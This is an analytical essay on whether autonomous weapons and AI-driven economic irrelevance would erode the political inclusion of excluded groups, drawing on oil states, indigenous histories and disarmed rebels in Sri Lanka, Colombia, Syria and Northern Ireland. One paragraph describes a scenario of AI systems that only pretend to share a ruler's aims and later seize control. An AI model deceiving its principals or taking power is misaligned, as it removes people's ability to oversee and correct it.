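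Rebels have also used drones. In October 2023 an alliance of ethnic armies in northern Myanmar dropped explosives from commercial drones onto army posts, and captured many of the posts and several towns. The army then acquired more drones, and by 2025 it was retaking some of the lost ground. In Sudan the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with the army, used drones to strike Port Sudan, far from the front line, in May 2025. The group began as part of the state and appears to get its more advanced drones from abroad, so a poorer movement without a foreign patron may not be able to do the same.

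Syrian rebels used home-built drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The drones helped, but Assad fell so quickly mainly because his soldiers, though well armed, stopped fighting for him. Automated forces could prevent this kind of collapse, so Assad's fall gives other rulers a strong reason to want them.

People controlled most of the drones in these wars, so the wars are only a rough guide to autonomous weapons. A shortage of trained pilots and the jamming of radio links now limit both sides. Autonomy would reduce both problems. It would help rebels as well as governments, but a government could usually afford far more machines.

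### What could keep the weak dangerous

Cheap weapons may spread faster than governments can adapt to them. Von Knebel cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will be widely available to non-state groups within about two decades, and suggests that rulers might then still need to appease people they could not otherwise control. In the earlier example, a group with a 5 percent chance of winning received nothing, because war would cost it 5 units and bring in an expected 4. If cheap drones reduced that cost to 1 unit, the group would expect to gain 0.05 × 80 − 1 = 3 units from fighting, and the ruler would have reason to offer it 3. To get anything, the group would need a chance of winning above 1.25 percent, down from 6.25 percent.

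Three units is still much less than the 19 that a group with a 30 percent chance can get. Cheap weapons are also available to criminals and to factions that no leader controls. A ruler gains nothing from a deal with a leader who cannot stop the attacks, so he might respond with more surveillance.

AI models that anyone can download could help a weak group in similar ways, for example with planning, hacking or weapons design. Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities. But it expects companies and governments to keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves, and points out that companies already use their newest models internally for months before releasing them. If AI progress became very fast, a lead of a few months could decide a conflict, and equal access later would not help a group that the government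 had already defeated.

Automated forces still need fuel, ammunition, spare parts, electricity and computer chips. The people who provide these could refuse, as soldiers can, and an attack on a power line may disable machines that are hard to destroy directly. Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to entirely replace people in defence in the near term. Forethought argues that machines may eventually do much of the physical work as well. It cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and that large-scale production could bring this below $1, though only if robots also became much more capable. Human suppliers therefore protect a group only if they sympathise with it, and only until machines can supply themselves.

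Controlling a hostile population is also harder than defeating its army. Rebels can choose which pipeline, mine or railway to attack, while the government has to guard them all. Governments have usually needed some cooperation from the people they rule, because force alone could not make a modern economy work. But this need protects people only if the government wants something from them. If it wants the minerals under their land and has machines to dig them out, it could expel everyone who lives there. A government unwilling to do this may still have to bargain, but a willing one will find a small group in a remote area the easiest to remove.

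The machines might also disobey. Forethought considers a ruler who takes power with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims and later seize control. Fear of this could lead a ruler to keep human troops in reserve, which would preserve some of the old restraints on him. But he might not notice the danger, since openly unreliable systems would be less useful to him. An excluded group could not count on such systems to take its side. A machine might refuse to attack civilians if its designers had built it to follow the law, but they could perhaps remove that safeguard.

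These objections make it less likely that excluded groups will become completely helpless in the near future. They are weaker against the argument about bargaining, because a group can lose its share of power while it can still kill many people.

### Which groups would lose their threat first

Groups that depend on crowds and on the sympathy of the security forces would probably lose their leverage first. A minority that has given up its weapons, lives in a large city and has few members in the police or army can still make the government nervous by filling the streets. But the state has the most cameras and the best records in cities, and organisers have to make themselves known to the people they hope to bring out. The government can weaken such a group without autonomous weapons if it finds the organisers early and has enough obedient units to deal with anyone who still turns up.

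Rebel armies that must assemble a large force and march on the capital would probably come next, especially if no foreign government supplies them with drones and air defences. They may keep their home territory for years after losing any realistic chance of taking the state. Small insurgent groups in mountains or forests near a friendly border would be the hardest to disarm.

This order is awkward for the theory of power sharing in weak states. Roessler and Ohls consider large groups near the capital best placed to win a share of power, but these groups have the most to lose from technology that protects the capital. Remote insurgencies might keep more of their military strength. Governments might therefore face opponents who can go on killing soldiers in distant provinces but cannot force anyone in the capital to share power.

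Large groups near the capital have an advantage over smaller ones because they usually have members throughout the army, the police and the ministries, including some who run the new systems. As long as those people keep their jobs and use their own judgement, the group can still make an order fail. A ruler who meant to exclude the group would therefore have reason to remove them before relying on the machines, and a purge of technicians and junior officers could be the group's last warning while it could still respond.

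## Whether economic irrelevance would end inclusion

Governments that do not fear their citizens may still need them as workers and taxpayers, as Britain and the United States did after conscription ended. If AI systems could do almost every job, governments might lose that reason for including people too. A group is economically irrelevant when its work and taxes add almost nothing to output or state revenue. Citizens of some oil states have come fairly close to this, as did many indigenous peoples after settlers took their land.

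### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can affect who holds power. A state funded by taxes on work has reason to pay for schools, roads and fair courts, because these make its citizens more productive, but a state funded by AI revenue would get little back from such spending. Drago and Laine compare it to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of resource-rich countries to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

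Suppose schooling costs the state 10 units per child and raises the child's later earnings by 50. At a tax rate of 30 percent, the state gets back 15 units, a profit of 5. If competition from machines cuts the gain in earnings to 20, the state gets back only 6. Parents may want human teachers as much as ever, but a government interested only in revenue would close the school. To keep it open, the government would need another reason worth at least 4 units per child, such as winning votes or preventing riots.

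Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to prepare their people for other work. Those owners also need officials and soldiers, whom AI might replace. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time, but they think competition between states would wear that resistance down. A state that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind one that spent the money on more AI.

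Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries more about the ties between social classes. Medieval lords exploited their peasants but could not grow their own food, so they had to protect the people who grew it and live among them. A family that owns a car factory today needs workers and customers, and it pays tax on its wages and profits. With good enough robots, the family could use the factory to make household machines that grew its food and sewed its clothes. The government would then have no sales or wages to tax, and the family might rarely meet anyone poorer than itself. Carvalho presents this as a worst case, not a forecast. Cheap AI that anyone could run would not rule it out, because it would create more owners who still had no need for workers.

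Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, find that consumption taxes could become a main source of revenue once AI displaces human labour, but may be inadequate later if AI systems absorb a growing share of resources. However, a consumption tax does not make a person without work valuable to the treasury. If the state gives someone 100 units and takes back 20 when he spends them, it is still 80 units worse off.

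The obvious reply is that governments could more easily afford to be generous. A government with ten times its present income might hardly notice the 4 units it loses on each child's schooling. Drago and Laine answer that neither greed nor rivalry between states has a natural limit, and that people without power should not count on others' abundance. That is a good reason to want more than a promise of money, but it does not show that rulers would refuse to spend a small part of a vast income on their citizens. The oil states offer some evidence on whether they would.

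### Two kinds of leverage

Losing economic leverage matters most to a group that has no threat capability to fall back on. History offers a case of each combination.

| Threat capability | Economic leverage | Case | What the group received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Swedish workers, 1918 | Equal voting rights |
| Yes | Little | Rebels in Dhofar, Oman, around 1970 | Schools, clinics and money, but no share of power |
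| Little | Yes | Kuwait's pearl merchants, 1910 | The ruler withdrew new taxes |
| Little | Little | Native nations on the US Plains after 1890 | Further loss of land |

A general strike in 1909 had shown that Swedish workers could stop much of the economy. When revolution broke out in Germany in November 1918, Swedish conservatives had reason to fear that it would spread, and within weeks they accepted universal suffrage. Either the power to strike or the threat of revolution might have been enough on its own, so the case does not show which mattered more.

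Kuwait's merchants had no army, but before oil the ruler relied largely on revenue from pearling and trade. When Sheikh Mubarak raised taxes, several leading pearl merchants left for Bahrain and took their crews with them. He dropped the taxes and asked them to come back. After Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, its rulers no longer needed the merchants' money. Government contracts and protection from foreign competitors helped the merchants stay wealthy, but they lost much of their political influence.

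Kuwait does not fit the intelligence curse perfectly, though. It elected a parliament in 1963, when oil was already paying for the state. Iraq had claimed the whole country two years earlier, and the ruler had good reason to want his citizens' loyalty. The parliament was the strongest in the Gulf for decades, but emirs suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024. Oil income did not prevent the emirs from sharing power, but it made the parliament easier to close because they did not need it to approve taxes.

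### Gulf citizens and Gulf workers

Migrant workers in the Gulf monarchies build the cities, staff the hospitals and do most of the work in private companies. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population. Yet migrant workers across the region cannot vote, and very few ever become citizens. If rulers included people for their usefulness, the Gulf monarchies would have given these workers political rights first.

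These workers are essential as a group but have little economic leverage, because rulers can replace them. Under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, which some Gulf states have loosened, a worker's right to stay depends on an employer. In 2013 the Emirates ordered the deportation of dozens of workers after a strike at the construction company Arabtec. About 400,000 Palestinians lived in Kuwait in 1990, many of them teachers, engineers and officials. Many fled the Iraqi invasion, and afterwards the government, which blamed Palestinians for supporting Iraq, drove out most of those who had stayed. It hired Egyptians and South Asians to replace them.

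Being able to stop work gives a group little power if someone or something else will do the work. Workers could face this problem long before AI made them irrelevant. A strike by drivers loses much of its force once machines can drive, even if the company still employs thousands of drivers it has not yet replaced.

Many Gulf citizens hold government jobs that add little to output, and they pay little or no tax, yet they receive free schooling and health care, subsidised power and often help with housing. Most of this support is a share of the state's oil wealth. Saudi Arabia gets about three-quarters of its state revenue from oil, according to Drago and Laine, and its citizens have never elected a national legislature. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi government promised about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, wages and benefits, but did not offer parliamentary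 elections.

Citizens' benefits also depend on how much the state can spare. Gulf governments have cut subsidies and introduced new taxes when oil income fell. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) used two survey experiments to measure how Qataris rank competing benefits when they have to choose between them. The rankings could help a government decide which cuts would cause the least anger, but Qataris have no vote that would force it to follow the rankings.

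Being economically useful does not guarantee inclusion. Enslaved people in the American South and Black miners under apartheid were indispensable to the people who excluded them. Usefulness does not seem necessary for an income, but it is harder to tell whether it is necessary for power. Retired people in democracies do little paid work but often have great influence over elections. However, they once worked, most of them have working relatives, and working voters expect to grow old themselves. A population that had never been useful and never would be might get less sympathy.

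### Why some oil states are generous

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares how the rulers of Oman and Equatorial Guinea used similar natural resource incomes, slightly more than $8,000 per person in each country between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept control of the oil money.

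Oman's rulers had not always been generous. In 1968, with oil money already arriving, Sultan Said's budget gave 75 percent to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it "educated the people". By then, rebels in the southern region of Dhofar had taken up Marxism and meant to overthrow monarchies across the Gulf. In 1970 another group attacked the army in northern Oman, and Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British help. The country had 3 schools that year and 68 in 1973.

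Qaboos also kept spending heavily on the army, which he could afford because oil income was rising so fast. British diplomats reported that the new services were winning Dhofaris back to the government. Their reports make it fairly clear that Qaboos saw development as a way to prevent revolution, although British advisers were pressing him in the same direction.

Eibl and Hertog then tested the explanation on countries around the world. For oil-rich countries that faced a mass movement trying to replace the central government, they estimated how those countries would have developed without one. Fifteen years after such a threat began, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher than the estimates. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements had no similar effect, and neither did threats to the central government in countries without much oil. Like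 Roessler and Ohls's theory of power sharing, these results suggest that rulers make concessions to people who could take the capital, but not to people who want to secede.

The finding is bad news for a group that loses its ability to threaten its rulers before they become rich. AI income might make welfare affordable, as oil did in Oman, but no rebels would frighten the rulers into paying for it. They may instead act like the rulers of Equatorial Guinea, who spent little of their country's oil income on welfare.

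Oman's later history is more encouraging, because its people's health kept improving for more than thirty years after the government had defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976. Eibl and Hertog argue that welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them gives opponents a cause to unite around. This counts against Drago and Laine's objection that a regime which buys off its people can always return to repression. It can, but Oman's rulers evidently preferred to keep paying. But they may still have feared another revolt, and in 2011 Qaboos answered protests by promising 50,000 jobs. If surveillance and automated security forces made revolt impossible, cutting benefits would be less risky.

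Norway has done far better with its oil than either country. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, and its people govern themselves. Drago and Laine attribute this to strong institutions, since Norway had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship before its oil boom and remained one. But Norway is a weak test of economic irrelevance because its government still depends on Norwegians' earnings and work. Only about 30 percent of government revenue comes from oil, and the state could not run hospitals or extract the oil without Norwegian workers.

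### Whether oil causes dictatorship

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) concludes that oil wealth helps dictatorships survive. It reports that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico successfully democratized between 1960 and 2008. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy, though the link varied considerably between regions and kinds of institutions.

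One explanation is that people who pay no tax ask less of their government. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers in which a treatment about taxation led people to monitor public officials more closely, but one about windfall income did not. If this holds more widely, economic irrelevance could weaken citizens both because the state would need them less and because they might demand less of it.

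Other researchers doubt that oil is the cause. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over two centuries and found that changes in oil income did not predict later changes in democracy. Ross replies that the amount of oil income matters more than its short-term rises and falls, and that the effect began only around 1980. Most oil-rich developing countries had nationalised their oil industries by then, so the money went to rulers instead of foreign companies. Dictatorships with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies between 1960 and 1979, but after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely to.

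O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil on any of three measures of democracy and rights. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, accept that there may be a curse but think it hardly exists outside the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They argue that the small Gulf states distort the statistics through survivorship bias, because a tiny monarchy without oil might never have become an independent country and so would not appear in the data. When they corrected for this, they no longer found evidence of a curse. They also point out that Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while producing a lot of oil.

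Oil has probably helped some dictators keep power since about 1980, though how much it helped seems to depend on who controlled the money and what institutions the dictators already had. The evidence that oil destroys established democracies is much weaker. If AI revenue had similar effects, it would harm people hoping to gain a share of power under a dictator more than people who already vote in a secure democracy.

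Ross's point about nationalisation complicates the comparison with AI, because rulers gained from oil once the state owned it, but private companies own most advanced AI. A government could therefore come to depend on a few companies instead of on its citizens, and Carvalho expects these companies to demand a say in how the government spends their taxes. The political scientist Thad Dunning argues that oil has helped democracy in very unequal countries, because a government with oil money has less need to tax the rich, who then have less reason to oppose elections. This effect would be weaker with privately owned AI. The companies' profits would be the main thing left to tax, so their owners would still have reason to oppose elections.

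No oil state is a full test of the argument that economic irrelevance would end inclusion. Gulf rulers can do without their citizens' taxes, but they still employ citizens as officers and officials, and they belong to the same tribes and families as many of the people they rule. Oil states therefore provide evidence about rulers who do not need their people's money, but much less about rulers who do not need their people at all.

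### Indigenous peoples after defeat

Carvalho considers colonialism's effect on indigenous societies the closest precedent for the worst outcome of AI. Colonial governments took land and children and suppressed religious and economic customs, and many communities lost skills they had practised for thousands of years. Carvalho fears that people who cannot compete with AI would also stop learning skills and passing them on. The precedent fits political inclusion even better, because many indigenous peoples lost both economic and military leverage. European colonists in North America had once needed native nations as suppliers of furs and as allies in war, but by the late nineteenth century settlers mostly wanted their land.

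The United States had ratified about 370 treaties with native nations when Congress ended treaty-making in 1871. The House of Representatives wanted the change partly because only the Senate voted on treaties. Some nations could still fight, and the Lakota and their allies destroyed much of a cavalry regiment at the Little Bighorn in 1876. But commercial hunters were wiping out the bison that the Lakota lived on, which left them dependent on government rations. That August, Congress refused to pay for more food until the Lakota gave up the Black Hills, where prospectors had found gold. An 1868 treaty required the consent of three-quarters of adult men for any such sale, but Congress took the land after only about a tenth had signed.

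The rations are a warning to anyone who would depend on a universal income from the state. They kept people alive, but they also let the government force a concession it had not won in battle.

In 1887 the Dawes Act began dividing reservations into family plots and opening much of the remaining land to settlers. Many of its supporters believed that private property would help native people join American society. Native nations held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress stopped the policy. Most of that loss came after the army ended large-scale armed resistance at Wounded Knee in 1890. The native population fell from perhaps two to five million before Europeans arrived to about 237,000 in the 1900 census. Disease caused much of that decline, so loss of leverage explains the loss of land better than the fall in population.

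Congress made all Native Americans citizens in 1924, 34 years after the Wounded Knee massacre. More than 10,000 had served in the First World War, so the reform may partly have been a reward for military service, as the vote was for conscripts elsewhere. Arizona and New Mexico still kept many from voting until 1948. In the 1950s Congress reversed course and ended its recognition of more than a hundred tribes. It did not let tribes run federal programmes for their members until 1975, 85 years after the massacre. By then activists had occupied Alcatraz Island and the village of Wounded Knee, which embarrassed the government but did not endanger it.

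Australia's governments signed no treaties with Aboriginal peoples. Estimates of the Aboriginal population in 1788 range from about 300,000 to more than a million, and by the 1920s fewer than 100,000 were left. Police and settlers carried out one of the last large massacres at Coniston in 1928. Aboriginal people in every state could vote in national elections from 1962. In 1967, almost 91 percent of voters agreed to count Aboriginal people in the official population and let the national parliament make laws for them. In the Mabo case of 1992, the High Court accepted for the first time that their ownership of land had survived British settlement. The peoples around Sydney had lost their war by about 1816, some 176 years earlier.

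The history of Aboriginal stockmen is an unusually direct test of whether rights depend on economic usefulness. Cattle stations in northern Australia relied on their work for decades while paying them little or nothing. When the stockmen won equal wages in the late 1960s, many station owners dismissed them and mustered cattle with helicopters and fewer men. Yet Aboriginal people gained legal rights as their economic position worsened. A 1976 law began returning land to them in the Northern Territory, and Aboriginal owners now hold about half of the Territory.

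Much of that land was desert or otherwise of little use to settlers. The Mabo ruling left private freehold intact, and Congress returned very little of the land it had sold after 1887. The majority restored rights mainly where it had little to lose. Economic irrelevance had not prevented people from regaining a place in politics, but most of those who suffered the losses had died by then, and their descendants did not recover most of what had been taken.

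Māori in New Zealand gained representation much sooner. In 1867 the colonial parliament created four Māori seats and let all Māori men vote for them, twelve years before all settler men could vote. Māori forces had been fighting the colony on and off since 1845, and in 1868 the war leader Tītokowaru defeated its troops more than once. Besides fearing Māori forces, politicians wanted to reward Māori who had fought on the government's side and to limit Māori influence in the ordinary districts. By population, Māori should have had about 15 seats rather than four.

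New Zealand's Parliament meant the Māori seats to last five years, but it made them permanent in 1876, four years after the wars ended, and they still exist. The four Māori members could not outvote more than seventy others, though, and the Māori share of North Island land fell from about 80 percent in 1860 to 40 percent in 1890. A group may keep its vote because the vote changes so little that other politicians can safely ignore it.

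In all three countries, the people who eventually restored indigenous rights were settlers' descendants who had votes, jobs and influence. Australia's constitution changed in 1967 because millions of people who had nothing to gain from it voted yes, and because politicians had to accept the result. If AI made most people economically irrelevant at once, a displaced group could still have many sympathisers, but they might have no more power than the group itself.

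## What happened to groups that lost their armies

A direct way to test whether a group's political inclusion depends on the threat it poses is to follow the group before and after its fighters stopped worrying the government. Tamils in Sri Lanka, former guerrillas in Colombia, Kurds in Syria, republicans in Northern Ireland and Christians in Lebanon all went through this change between 1989 and 2026. The important facts in each case are what the rulers had promised, when the group lost its ability to threaten them, how much power it had afterwards, and whether anything else could explain the result.

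### Sri Lanka: promises that faded after the victory

Sri Lanka comes closest to what we would expect if governments stopped including groups that no longer threatened them. From 1983 the Tamil Tigers fought for a separate state in the north and east, where most of the Tamil minority lives. In 1987 India pressed the government into an accord, and Parliament then passed the 13th Amendment to the constitution, which created an elected council for every province. The amendment gives the councils powers over land and police, but no president has handed over either. The Tigers rejected the councils as too weak and went on fighting, so the north and east had an elected council only from 1988 to 1990.

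President Mahinda Rajapaksa, who took office in 2005, set up an all-party committee to draft a settlement while his army prepared to win the war. He told India and other governments that he would carry out the 13th Amendment in full and then go beyond it. The Tigers had run a large part of the country with their own army, a small navy and a few light aircraft. In May 2009 the Sri Lankan army destroyed them and killed their leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran. Few groups have lost their ability to fight so suddenly or so completely. Days after the defeat, Rajapaksa repeated his promise about the amendment in a joint statement with the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon.

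The president did not keep this promise. The government never published the committee's final report. In 2011 it opened talks with the Tamil National Alliance, the main Tamil party group, but the talks collapsed within a year. It then moved rural development work from the provinces to a ministry under the president's brother. When the Supreme Court ruled that the move needed the provinces' consent, Parliament impeached the chief justice. By mid-2013 ministers were discussing whether to remove the provincial councils' powers over land and police before the north could elect a council.

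The north still voted that September, and the Tamil National Alliance won 30 of the 38 seats. India had pressed for the election, the UN Human Rights Council had passed two critical resolutions, and Rajapaksa was about to host a Commonwealth summit that other leaders might boycott. Northern Tamils therefore got their own provincial council four years after losing their army, which would probably have prevented the election had it survived. This counts against the theory that groups gain representation only when they are dangerous. But the council could do little, because its staff were controlled by a governor whom the president appointed, at first a retired general, and whose approval it needed for spending measures.

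Tamil votes had more effect than the council. In January 2015 Rajapaksa lost the presidency to Maithripala Sirisena, whose lead in the north and east was larger than his lead in the country as a whole. The new government sent a civilian governor to the north, returned some of the land the army held and started work on a new constitution. This fits the argument that divided politicians will court a group that threatens nobody. Work on the constitution stalled when Sirisena's coalition collapsed in 2018, and a year later Gotabaya Rajapaksa, who had run the defence ministry during the final campaign against the Tigers, won the presidency with hardly any Tamil votes.

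By then the councils had lapsed. Their terms had ended between 2017 and 2019, and Parliament had changed the electoral system without agreeing on the new boundaries it required. At the start of 2026, none of Sri Lanka's nine provinces had an elected council, and governors appointed by the president were running all of them. The government elected in 2024 had promised to hold provincial elections but had not set a date.

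Keeping power from Tamils was not the government's only reason for neglecting the councils, since seven of the nine provinces have Sinhalese majorities. Many Sinhalese had never wanted the councils, which existed mainly because of India. Still, the Tigers' defeat removed the government's pressing reason to make them work. The wording of the amendment was safe because abolishing the councils would take a two-thirds majority in Parliament and anger India, but the councils themselves were still vulnerable because a government risks very little by failing to hold elections.

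### Colombia: ten seats with an end date

Colombia's government promised the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) seats in Congress for a fixed time, and it kept that promise. The guerrillas had been at war with the state for five decades when they signed a peace accord in 2016. They were much weaker than they had been around 2000 and had no realistic chance of taking Bogotá. In 2017 they handed their weapons to the United Nations. The accord guaranteed their new party, now called Comunes, ten seats for two terms. After that, the party had to compete under the same rules as other parties (Newsday, 2026).

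Comunes' ten seats out of nearly 300 gave former commanders a public platform and a salary, but were too few to block a law. The seats also gave the party time to find voters, but its vote fell from about 89,300 in 2018 to 50,100 in 2022. An ordinary party needed 509,000 votes in 2022, or 3 percent of the total, to keep its legal status. For the election of 8 March 2026, Comunes joined Fuerza Ciudadana, a left-wing movement, and put that movement's orange logo on the ballot instead of its own red rose.

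Comunes won no seats. The threshold had risen to 584,362 votes, according to *CNE ratificó la pérdida de personería jurídica del partido Comunes* (Vela Hoyos, 2026). Semana's *Se acaba Comunes* (2026) reports that the National Electoral Council confirmed the party's loss of legal status in a resolution dated 1 October, after the special period under the accord had ended.

The seats lapsed as both sides had agreed, so the government did not break its word to the disarmed group. The end date may still reflect FARC's weakness in 2016, since a stronger group might have held out for permanent seats. But the party's main problem was its unpopularity with voters. FARC had kidnapped thousands of people and bombed dozens of villages, and in the week before the election the public saw a video in which its former commanders accepted charges of recruiting at least 18,000 children.

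The M-19 guerrillas, another Colombian group, did far better without any guaranteed seats. They disarmed in March 1990, and that December their party won 19 of the 70 elected seats in the assembly that wrote a new constitution. Gustavo Petro, a former member, was president from 2022 to 2026. Both groups gave up their weapons, so disarmament cannot explain why one prospered and the other disappeared from Congress.

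Most of the accord's other promises were to rural Colombians in general, and the state has kept them unevenly. The United Nations (2026) reported that by June 2026 the state had delivered almost 370,000 hectares of land, against a goal of 3 million, and had issued final titles for less than a third of the land delivered. It had done better at legally recognizing land that people already farmed, reaching about 4.1 million of a planned 7 million hectares. Congress ended its session without passing the law that new land courts needed to start work.

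More than 11,000 former fighters were still in the reintegration programme. Much of what they receive is a spoils transfer. In February the reintegration agency stopped paying a monthly allowance to about 2,600 of them who had formal jobs, because it was short of money. Some have a small role in local politics, and at least 27 won places on community boards in April. Attackers had killed 501 former fighters by late September, including 13 in 2026, according to Radio Santa Fe's *Jefe de la ONU pide dar continuidad a la implementación del Acuerdo* (2026). Killings were less frequent than in earlier years, but attempted killings had risen from 5 in 2025 to 15.

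Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office in August, is the third president since the one who signed the accord. Radio Santa Fe reports that his government said it would meet its legal obligations but had not explained how, and that it announced a review of the land programmes. In October his foreign minister asked the Security Council to change the mandate of the UN mission that monitors the accord (Fernández Sosa, 2026, *Colombia pide en ONU modificar mandato de Misión de Verificación*). The accord could therefore weaken further without anyone formally cancelling it.

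One of the accord's political reforms is more likely to last. Iván Cepeda, who lost the presidential election by less than a percentage point, took a seat in the Senate under an opposition law that the accord had called for. Any large party may need that law after a defeat, so even politicians who dislike the former guerrillas have reason to keep it.

Some of FARC's fighters never accepted the accord, and others, including its chief negotiator, Iván Márquez, later took up arms again. The largest dissident group, Estado Mayor Central, set off a bomb on a main road in Cauca in April 2026 that killed 21 civilians. Illegal armed groups of all kinds grew from about 15,000 members in 2022 to about 28,000, according to government figures cited in Global Issues' *Colombia peace deal must endure as insecurity grows, Security Council hears* (2026).

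This violence gives Comunes little bargaining power. The dissidents fight mainly over territory and illegal trade in remote regions, and Comunes cannot offer to stop the fighting. The government has some reason to support former fighters to keep them from joining the dissidents, and the UN makes this argument for funding reintegration. But the armed groups also threaten former fighters and extort money from their businesses, so the violence hurts ex-combatants more than it helps them.

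### Syria: a decree before the collapse

Syria's Kurds lost most of their military strength in two days. The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led army that the United States had backed against the Islamic State, governed much of the north-east when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In March 2025 the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed with the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, to merge the SDF and its civil administration into the state by the end of the year. The two men could not agree on whether SDF fighters would join the national army as whole units or one by one. This mattered because fighters who stay together under their own officers can still resist if the government breaks the deal.

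Fighting began in Aleppo on 6 January 2026 and spread east on the 17th. According to *Integration or conflict in northeastern Syria?* (Lister 2026), the SDF lost about 80 percent of its territory within 24 hours because its Arab fighters, who made up 65 to 70 percent of its force, changed sides. The government had been courting the Arab tribes since late 2025. The SDF also lost 10 of its 13 large oil and gas sites, and oil had provided about 77 percent of its revenue. Its American allies did not intervene.

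An agreement of 18 January reflected this defeat. It required the SDF to hand over two provinces, the border crossings and the oil fields, and its fighters to join the army as individuals. A fuller agreement followed on 30 January, though *From agreement to dissolution* (Alalouni, 2026), a timeline from Syria's state news agency, dates it to the 29th. It let SDF fighters form three brigades in a single army division, with a further brigade for the town of Kobani. It also provided for Kurdish officials in local and central government, including a governor for Hasakah province (Chatham House, *What recent developments in Syria mean for the Kurds*, 2026).

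The Kurds thus got better terms less than two weeks after their collapse. This seems odd if a group's share depends on its strength, but their army, which could no longer hold the north-east, could still make the rest of it hard to conquer. The government had taken the easier areas, leaving the Kurdish-majority ones where the SDF's most committed fighters lived. The SDF was also still attacking with suicide drones. Mediators feared a long insurgency, and the United States was pressing both sides to settle.

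On 16 January, between the fighting in Aleppo and the collapse, Sharaa issued Decree 13 on Kurdish rights. It made Kurdish a national language that schools in Kurdish-majority areas could teach, gave citizenship to all Syrian Kurds, made the Kurdish new year a public holiday and banned discriminatory language in the media. No previous Syrian government had offered the Kurds so much. In 1962 the state had stripped about 120,000 of them of citizenship.

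The decree is hard to treat as inclusion without leverage, because the SDF still held most of the north-east when Sharaa issued it on 16 January. The government's main offensive there began the next day. Sharaa granted the rights directly to Kurdish civilians rather than through a deal with Abdi, which gave them less reason to depend on the SDF or fight for it. Assad similarly gave citizenship to many stateless Kurds in April 2011, a few weeks after protests broke out against him. Granting citizenship can keep people out of a revolt while giving up less power than granting a ministry would, and Sharaa gave up no control over the army or the budget with the decree.

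This interpretation has limits. The decree cannot explain why the SDF collapsed, because the fighters who deserted were Arabs and had nothing to gain from it. Sharaa also had foreign governments to impress, and may have believed that equal citizenship was right or would make the country easier to govern. The government also kept carrying out the decree after its victory. Within two weeks the interior ministry had ordered officials to issue citizenship papers, and the education ministry had ordered work on a Kurdish curriculum. But Kurdish forces still existed then, so these steps are weak evidence of what a government does for powerless people.

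On 25 August, Abdi announced that the SDF and the Kurdish-led administration had dissolved (Xinhua, *Syria's Kurdish-led group announces dissolution*, 2026). He used the occasion to ask for education in Kurdish, so he evidently did not regard the matter as settled. A few days earlier, Aldroubi (2026) noted in *SDF integration into Syrian state marks milestone but key tensions unresolved* that Kurdish rights were still not in the constitution, so rights granted by decree could be revoked by another decree.

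By mid-November the results were mixed. According to McKeever (2026), in *This Week in Northern Syria [44.2026]*, the higher education ministry had approved a merger into a state university for only two of the eight colleges at Rojava University, which the Kurdish administration had founded. Officials were telling students at the other six to apply elsewhere. Government supporters had attacked a demonstration about the Kurdish curriculum in Hasakah. But about a third of the 14,000 registered families displaced from the Ras al-Ain area had gone home since August, and at least one former SDF commander held a post under the defence ministry.

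The Kurds can still use some force. When government supporters tried to reach the city of Qamishli on 13 November to demand full state control of the province, the security forces turned them back, and masked, armed Kurdish men drove through Arab districts of the city. If the new brigades keep their own officers, the government may keep treating the January agreement as a bargain with people who can resist. If the government breaks up those units or transfers them to other provinces, the case will be a better test of whether political inclusion lasts once a group can no longer fight.

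### Northern Ireland: more power after disarming

In Northern Ireland, disarmament let republicans into government. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had fought for almost three decades to end British rule. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland, were to govern together. Parties receive ministries in line with their seats. In practice, the first minister and deputy first minister come from opposite sides. They have equal powers, and neither can stay in office if the other resigns.

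An international commission confirmed in September 2005 that the IRA had put its weapons beyond use. The British government had suspended Northern Ireland's shared government in October 2002, so Sinn Féin, the IRA's political ally, could not be expelled from it at the time. The Democratic Unionist Party, by then the largest party, had opposed the 1998 agreement and refused to govern with Sinn Féin while the IRA was armed, but it agreed to do so in May 2007. London transferred policing and justice to the shared government in 2010, and in 2024 Sinn Féin's Michelle O'Neill became the first nationalist to be first minister.

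These events go against the simple claim that a group is included as long as it is dangerous. They fit Meng and colleagues' condition of challenger willingness. Unionist politicians could not easily defend sitting in a cabinet with a party whose allies had a private army. Republicans lost some leverage by giving up the weapons, but doing so made them acceptable as partners.

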